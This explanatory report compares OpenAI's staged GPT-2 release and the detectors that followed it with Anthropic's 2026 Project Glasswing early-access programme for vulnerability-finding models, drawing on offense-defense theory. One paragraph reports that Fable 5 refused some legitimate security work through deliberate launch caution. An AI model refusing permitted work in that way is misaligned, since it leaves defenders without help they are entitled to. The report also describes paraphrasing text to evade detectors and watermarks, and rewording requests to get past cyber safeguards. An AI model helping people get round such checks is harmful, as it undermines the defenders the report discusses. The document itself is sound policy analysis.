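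OpenAI also had an academic program. OpenAI (2020) said that it was starting with "a very limited number of researchers", had tens of thousands of applicants, and was giving priority to work on fairness and representation. The first participants included the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, where researchers had built Grover. OpenAI did not mention a detector or a plan to help others build one in the announcement, although it put a file of unfiltered GPT-3 samples in a public code repository.

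Some groups with early access studied attacks. Middlebury used its academic access to test whether GPT-3 could imitate extremists, and recommended public policy, education and new social norms in response. WIRED's *GPT-3 Can Write Disinformation Now* describes how a group at Georgetown University spent six months using the model to write disinformation. This work was useful, but it measured the danger and did not produce a way to recognize the model's text.

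Defenders had no head start with ChatGPT. OpenAI released it to the public on November 30, 2022, two months before it published its new classifier.

Researchers had an unofficial head start. OpenAI sold access to the InstructGPT models, close relatives of ChatGPT, through its API, and by March 2022 it had dropped the waiting list. Anyone in a supported country could buy samples of instruction-following text for almost nine months before ChatGPT appeared, about as long as GPT-2's entire staged release. OpenAI was still late to release its own replacement detector. Demand from teachers and editors, which arrived with ChatGPT, probably did more to bring detectors to market than early access did.

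### Datasets, a research field and changed habits

The best evidence that the staged release had a lasting effect is that researchers kept using its public material. Gehrmann and colleagues tested GLTR on the released samples, and Sadasivan and colleagues were still using them four years later. OpenAI's detector became a standard baseline, though it also helped guide paraphrase attacks.

A field of detection research existed before ChatGPT. *Machine Generated Text (2022)*, a survey, cites the Texas group's experiment, a dataset of machine-written scientific text, and a shared task in which research teams competed on the same data to detect artificial text in Russian.

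It is harder to say how much of this field grew from the staged release. Several early projects did not need the withheld models. Solaiman and colleagues describe a Facebook team that trained detectors on text from its own generators, and another group that fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to write fake Yelp and Amazon reviews, then correctly detected up to 97% of them with Grover. Publicity may have been as important as access. OpenAI signaled to researchers in the field that machine-generated text was a problem worth working on when it said a model was too dangerous to publish, but it could have sent the same message with a full release and a warning.

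OpenAI's example changed what some other developers published. The Grover team temporarily withheld its largest model from the general public, Hugging Face kept some of its models private, and AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. The most direct evidence is that Leahy had a model ready and changed his mind about publishing it. OpenAI also worked with the Partnership on AI, an industry and nonprofit group, on norms for publishing risky research.

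These habits did not amount to coordination. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI largely could not find out how far other groups had got with their replications, which it needed to know to judge how long a delay would last. OpenAI soon came to prefer selling access. It explained in 2020 that doing so with GPT-3 would help pay for its research and let it cut off abusers, which it could not do with GPT-2 once the weights were public. The decision to sell access made account monitoring possible. The experience with GPT-2 may have contributed to that decision, but GPT-3's size and the need for revenue were sufficient reasons on their own.

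### The argument for publishing generators

Zellers and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same risk. They argued that a serious adversary can train a generator without anyone's permission, since Grover cost only about $35,000, including the data. They also argued that the best detector for a generator's text is the generator itself, so keeping good generators private would deprive defenders of their best tool and barely hinder adversaries. Zellers added in The Gradient that defenders needed the weights, and that a restricted interface would either fail to stop misuse or get in the way of research.

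OpenAI accepted that publication helped defense but replied, in Solaiman and colleagues' report, that "releasing models enables misuse itself and defenses are not impenetrable." Its results with RoBERTa were also evidence against the claim that a generator is the best detector of its own text.

The second step of the argument has not held up as Zellers and colleagues stated it. Companies such as Pangram need only samples from closed models, not the weights, to build detectors, and OpenAI had full access to ChatGPT but still lacked a usable detector in 2023. Grover recognized 96% of GPT-2's news articles without having trained on any, according to Zellers, but it missed nearly all of the propaganda from Middlebury's fine-tuned models.

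The weaker claim that defenders need some good generators to be public still holds. The likelihood tests depend on such models, and researchers also used them to test watermarks and find where detectors fail. Desai and colleagues' finding that general-purpose models are good detectors partly supports the original idea, but those models were for sale, so defenders could use them without the weights.

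OpenAI was right that publication also helps attackers, who can paraphrase text with an open model to avoid both watermarks and provider records. Nobody monitors the people who misuse open models at home, so it is unclear whether these models have caused more harm than they have prevented.

### When publication helps defenders more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought both sides of this debate were borrowing too much from computer security. When a researcher finds a flaw in a program, publishing it after a short wait usually makes people safer. The vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to everyone. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Gokaslan relied on this comparison when he told Shevlane and Dafoe that OpenAI's delay was too long, since delays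 for software flaws are often only about a month.

In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the effect of a publication depends on how much it adds to what attackers and defenders already have. Attackers gain little if they would have made the discovery anyway or can't use it. Those who gain most are in the framework's "Goldilocks zone", able to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders gain if they would not otherwise have had the knowledge, if an effective defense is possible, and if the people who need it will adopt it at a reasonable cost.

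Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the last two conditions held for machine text. Attackers exploit social habits, such as assuming that a customer wrote a fluent review, which a software update can't fix. Attackers can also train their systems against a detector. The Grover team had already seen this on a small scale. When it removed the articles that its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them. Even a detector that works may be too expensive, too intrusive or too prone to false alarms for people to use. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases.

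They were right about evasion, as later attacks on detectors show. The scans at NeurIPS and ICLR suggest they were too pessimistic about detection in ordinary use, because so many people didn't disguise their text. Unlike a propagandist, who has a strong reason to beat the detector, a hurried reviewer may not even think about it.

The framework also helps explain why the output dataset was the most useful thing OpenAI gave defenders. Weights help both sides, and a paper on how to train a model mainly helps people with the money and skill to train one, but samples are far more useful for detecting a model than for imitating it. Once a model is on sale, defenders can buy their own samples, so early access gives them only the extra weeks before launch.

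Gokaslan and Cohen argued that publishing their replication of GPT-2 did little harm because many other people could have copied the model. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that kind of reasoning because every group can make the same argument about the others. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. By that standard, the replication shows that one company can't hold back a model alone, but it leaves open whether a delay would have been worthwhile if everyone had observed it.

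Early access may help defenders more with models that find software vulnerabilities than it did with GPT-2, because a software patch keeps working after the next attack tool comes out, while a detector built for GPT-2 does not work for GPT-4.

### The missing comparison

Nobody can say how much misuse the staged release of GPT-2 prevented, because there was no second release of GPT-2 without a delay to compare it with. The models that others published in the fall of 2019 are a poor substitute, since OpenAI had at most a few months to watch for misuse of them. In addition, OpenAI looked for misuse mainly in public discussions, at a time when detectors were unreliable on text from fine-tuned models, so its evidence would have looked the same whether or not a competent group was quietly using GPT-2.

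The effect on detectors would be easier to measure. Pangram took about ten weeks to fix its poor performance on scientific abstracts written by GPT-5.4. A developer could give detector companies samples from some of its new models a month before launch, and from others only on launch day. Outside researchers could then record how long each detector took to reach a set catch rate, such as 95%, at a fixed false positive rate. After a few releases, they could compare the two groups to see how much time, if any, the early samples saved.

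## Early access to models that find software vulnerabilities

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations a model that could find and exploit software flaws, and withheld it from everyone else. This was the main defender-first release since GPT-2, and it has already produced defenses that should outlast the text detectors. Once developers fix a flaw, no later model can exploit it in the fixed version. But defenders have found flaws much faster than they have fixed them. By November, open-source maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

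### Project Glasswing

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, for example to read private files or take over a computer. Finding one in well-tested software used to take rare expertise. Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, could find them mostly by itself. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

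Anthropic announced its defender-first program on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company had eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and also opened its model to over 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use. These organizations were to fix their own systems and open-source software before attackers got models of similar ability. Anthropic called the project a step toward "a durable advantage" for defenders, a more ambitious goal than OpenAI had for its GPT-2 detectors.

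Anthropic's update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that by May 22 the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. The two versions contain different code, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the new model probably doesn't account for the whole increase. Still, Firefox is a good example of early access working as intended, because Mozilla had the model and also controlled the code, so it could fix what it found.

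In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. By October it had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws that partners found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). This number doesn't measure how many flaws were fixed. The company based it on a survey of some partners and expected the true figure to be at least five times higher. That estimate is hard to check, since the partners who replied may have had more to report than the others.

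### Later models and tiers of access

In June Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5, a public counterpart of its new Mythos 5. Fable 5 blocked security tasks that could help either an attacker or a defender. Anthropic was deliberately cautious at launch, so the model could also refuse some legitimate work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). US export controls then interrupted access to both models. The security company Fluid Attacks says the government lifted the controls on June 30, after which Fable 5 returned worldwide, but Mythos 5 at first only for some US organizations.

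Two months later, Anthropic gave more defenders indirect access to Mythos 5, as described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Business customers could have the model scan their code, but they received only a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Because they couldn't give the model instructions, they couldn't ask it to write an attack. The list could still help an attacker if the scanned code were an open-source library that many other people run.

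Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access. Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and confirming flaws. Red Team Access adds authorized attacks to test an organization's defenses. The Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access, which has the fewest safeguards. Anthropic tested the first two tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cybersecurity tasks. The Hacker News reports that the safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users, 46 with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access, where the model completed 34.

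These safeguards share a weakness with text detectors. A program has to classify each new request as part of an attack or not, and a user can reword a request it blocks. In May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It released Fable 5 within weeks. From then on, the defenders' head start depended partly on whether the new safeguards worked.

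### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI relies less on choosing who can use a model and more on limiting what the model will do for each user. It released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and lets verified security workers use it with fewer refusals through its Trusted Access for Cyber program. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with a flaw that was already public. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working attack on the flaw. With trusted access, it writes one for a test environment but won't use it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group under stricter checks, also helps with attacks on live targets. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable.

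OpenAI's program reached more defenders sooner. In April, when Glasswing had about 50 organizations, OpenAI was expanding trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In June it began letting security vendors build GPT-5.5 into their products, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports. OpenAI gave no count of fixed flaws when it described the program in May, so the two programs' results are difficult to compare.

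GPT-5.5 may also have shortened the head start Anthropic was trying to give its partners. OpenAI released it just over two weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing. Tests suggested that it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Attackers benefited only to the extent that they could get around GPT-5.5's refusals, which is hard for outsiders to measure.

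### Why a patch lasts longer than a detector

One flaw on Anthropic's public list was in NSS, Mozilla's library for encrypted connections. NSS had room for 22 items in a certain list, but a connection could involve 23. The extra item overwrote neighboring memory, an error that attackers can often use to crash a program or take it over. Developers can fix this by making room for 23 items or by rejecting the extra one. Either fix removes the flaw from every updated copy, so no person or AI model, including Mythos Preview and later models, can exploit it there.

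A patch removes a vulnerability, but a text detector has to judge each new text, which is why the 2019 detectors became less accurate as generators changed. A detector's errors can also lead to false accusations against writers, while a bad patch can at worst break the software or leave it insecure.

But a patch corrects only one mistake, and a large program may contain hundreds of others. Developers can prevent most errors like the one in NSS by rewriting old code in a memory-safe language. Anthropic mentions such rewriting as one use for Mythos Preview in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Rewriting takes much more work than patching, so it is better suited to a long head start.

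### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The best public figures on fixes come from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, which are separate from the vulnerabilities partners find in their private code. The table compares the numbers for May with those on Anthropic's public dashboard in November (Anthropic, 2026). The May numbers include those that Coopersmith (2026) copied from the dashboard into *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

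| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are mistaken and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

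*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, gives a much lower count of 217 flaws marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. Poireault's news article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeats this count. VulnCheck took it from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, while the 629 comes from the dashboard above the ledger. Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches and keeps most details secret until a disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference. The larger number is probably closer to the number of flaws maintainers have patched, but outsiders can't check all of it. By either count, most of the reported flaws are still unpatched.

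In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. First, many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public. Second, the company was probably missing some unannounced fixes. Third, maintainers, many of them volunteers, already had more reports than they could handle, including many poor ones written by AI, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Only the third reason still explains much in November. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier found the scarcity of patches suspicious and objected to the public having to take the company's claims on trust. He also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

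Checking the findings takes a lot of work as well. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed, or 94%, but only 1,862 had then gone to maintainers. Anthropic sent another 3,225 directly, without the outside check. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as minor and had yet to judge nine. This suggests that the 94% rate is a poor guide to reports that no person has checked, though curl is only one project and its maintainers may define vulnerabilities more strictly than the outside firms do.

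Companies have fixed their own code much faster than open-source maintainers have. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning product for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model weaker than Mythos Preview, to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as the maintainers had patched by November. Access to the strongest model therefore seems to have mattered less in fixing flaws than having staff with the time and authority to change the code.

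### HAWK, withdrawn before anyone used it

The clearest lasting gain from Mythos Preview was in cryptography. A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or website is authentic. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break most signatures in use today, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked in 2022 for additional replacements. HAWK had survived two years of expert review and was one of nine candidates left in the third round in 2026.

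HAWK takes a simple lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions, and disguises it with a secret transformation that an attacker has to recover. The cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a certain kind of extra symmetry would reduce this to a problem in about half as many dimensions, but they did not know of a usable symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found one. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a lattice specialist.

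For HAWK-256, a small practice version, the attack reduced the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. A large server could recover a key in under four hours. For the two versions meant for real use, The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated work fell from 2^150 to 2^108 and from 2^288 to 2^182. Those attacks are still far beyond any computer, but HAWK had lost much of its safety margin. Doubling the size of the parameters would have restored the margin but made HAWK uncompetitive with other schemes. The designers withdrew HAWK on July 29, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

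Nobody had deployed HAWK, so users did not have to install anything. The withdrawal protects everyone who might have relied on the scheme, including people who would never have updated their software. If NIST had standardized HAWK first, developers would have had to find and replace it in many products.

The model may mainly have sped up the discovery. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says only one modest step was missing from the earlier work, and HAWK's co-designer Leo Ducas says three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A person reached similar results later the same week. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about its attack in June, so if that person worked independently, the model was perhaps a month or two ahead. Anthropic did this work itself, without any Glasswing partner, so a developer can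 look for such flaws with an unreleased model even if it gives nobody else early access.

Checking a second result took longer than finding it. Mythos Preview took about a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

### Unpatched devices, excluded defenders and leaks

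A patch protects only the people who install it, and it can put others at greater risk because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team notes that much real-world harm comes from "N-days", flaws that are already public but that some device owners have not patched. In June 2026, it published research on how much language models can speed up attacks on these flaws. Faster attacks leave people less time to install each update. Glasswing could therefore protect Firefox users, whose browsers usually update themselves, while helping attackers target an old hospital device that runs the same kind of code.

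Many defenders had to wait for access. Organizations spent the first two months lobbying Anthropic for it, and by early June just over 200 companies and governments had it, according to Axios. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can now apply for Defense Access, according to Anthropic's support pages, but the safeguards in that tier blocked 46 of 50 test tasks.

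Policy researchers use the term differential access for giving defenders better access to a capability than attackers have. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), by Ee and colleagues, describes three approaches: promoting access, managing it, and denying it by default. Glasswing began close to denial by default, while OpenAI's program uses managed access. The paper also distinguishes "keystone defenders" from critical organizations whose security is less mature. Microsoft can run a powerful model on its own code and send the fixes to its customers. A small water company may have nobody to run the model, so it would probably gain more from a product with the model built in, or from help installing updates.

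Each added partner also gives access another place to leak. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorized access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems. If outsiders did get in, some attackers may have had the model during the head start. Keeping the group small lowers this risk but excludes more of the people who need the model.

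Developers also keep introducing new flaws. The Hacker News quotes a finding that AI-generated code introduced a security risk in roughly 44% of coding tasks, and warns that AI-written patches can do the same. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to check their software before release, which should catch some of these mistakes. A company that loses access or stops checking would keep its old patches but accumulate new flaws.

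### Few known attacks on the flaws Anthropic found

VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But successful early access could also explain the low number, since developers could patch many of the flaws before attackers learned about them.

Attackers may also have little need yet for the obscure flaws that Mythos Preview is good at finding. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team says that much of the harm comes from flaws that are already public. If so, a head start in finding new flaws does little for system owners who have not installed old updates, because attackers can still break in through the known flaws.

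### How more searching changes the balance

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), by Garfinkel and Dafoe, offers a way to think about what happens when attackers and defenders both get better tools. In their models of ground invasions and software attacks, greater investment by both sides helps attackers at first, because they can concentrate on the gaps defenders have left. Once defenders have covered nearly everything, further investment by both sides favors defense. They compare this to building a wall along a border, since a complete wall is far more than twice as useful as half of one.

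A simplified example shows why this might apply to vulnerabilities. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a probability p of finding any one of them, independently. The defender patches every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only by finding one that the defender missed, which has a probability of p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is therefore

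1 − [1 − p(1 − p)]^10

This is 61% when p is 0.1 and 94% when p is 0.5. It falls back to 61% when p is 0.9 and to 9% when p is 0.99. As everyone's tools improve, the program therefore becomes less safe at first and eventually much safer.

Now suppose that early access raises the defender's p to 0.9 while the attacker's stays at 0.1. The attacker's chance falls to about 10%. When attackers get the same tools and also reach 0.9, their chance returns to 61%. Every patch still works, but attackers now find flaws that the defender missed. So a head start can produce lasting patches without keeping the program safe. The example is too pessimistic if both sides use similar models that find mostly the same flaws, because whoever searches first then has a lasting advantage.

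All of this assumes that defenders fix the flaws they find. If they patched only 12% of them, as in Anthropic's open-source scans so far, the attacker would almost certainly have a usable flaw when p is 0.99. More searching by both sides would then only help the attacker.

### When a head start produces a durable defense

Policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, so a government trying to keep a dangerous ability from criminals forever would have to control more and more computers and people. Toner therefore recommends using the buffer to prepare. Society can lengthen it by temporarily delaying wide release or by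 recognizing earlier which abilities are coming. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, similarly argue that limiting the spread of AI gets less feasible as more companies develop it, and that society also needs to adapt.

Toner admits that adaptation may fail if the buffer is too short or the changes are too difficult, or if someone finds a way to make models that are already public much more dangerous. GPT-2 and Glasswing suggest some more specific conditions for success:

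- **The defense removes a weakness.** Patching NSS and withdrawing HAWK did this. A text detector or a filter on a model's requests has to recognize each new attempt instead, so it needs constant updating.
- **Defenders can find most of what attackers will find.** Otherwise the attackers simply use what is left. A general repair, such as a move to a memory-safe language, makes it less important to find every flaw.
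- **The whole repair fits into the head start.** That includes checking the flaw, writing the patch and getting people to install it. A high- or critical-severity bug from Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and the usual disclosure rules allow about 45 more days for users to update. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. That is enough time for one flaw, but not for thousands of flaws waiting for a few volunteers.
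- **Someone keeps looking afterward.** Old patches go on working, but they don't cover new code or flaws that only a later model can find.

Shevlane and Dafoe had already stressed in 2020 that a defense must be possible and that people must adopt it. The experience with Glasswing suggests that money and staff for repairs may also help more than additional searching. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organizations at the start of the project, and in August it announced a fund of $35 million in credits for using its models for patching and related work. The credits help maintainers write patches, but they don't pay anyone to review those patches.

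Toner also applies adaptation buffers to biology, where AI could help people create dangerous pathogens. She suggests that society could use the time to, for example, screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. By the conditions above, protective equipment and broad vaccines look most like patches, since they could work against a pathogen nobody has designed yet. DNA screening is closer to a text detector, because a design tool might produce a harmful sequence that the screening program doesn't recognize. Vaccines also take far longer than software updates to develop, test and distribute, so a useful head start in biology would probably need to be much longer than Glasswing's.
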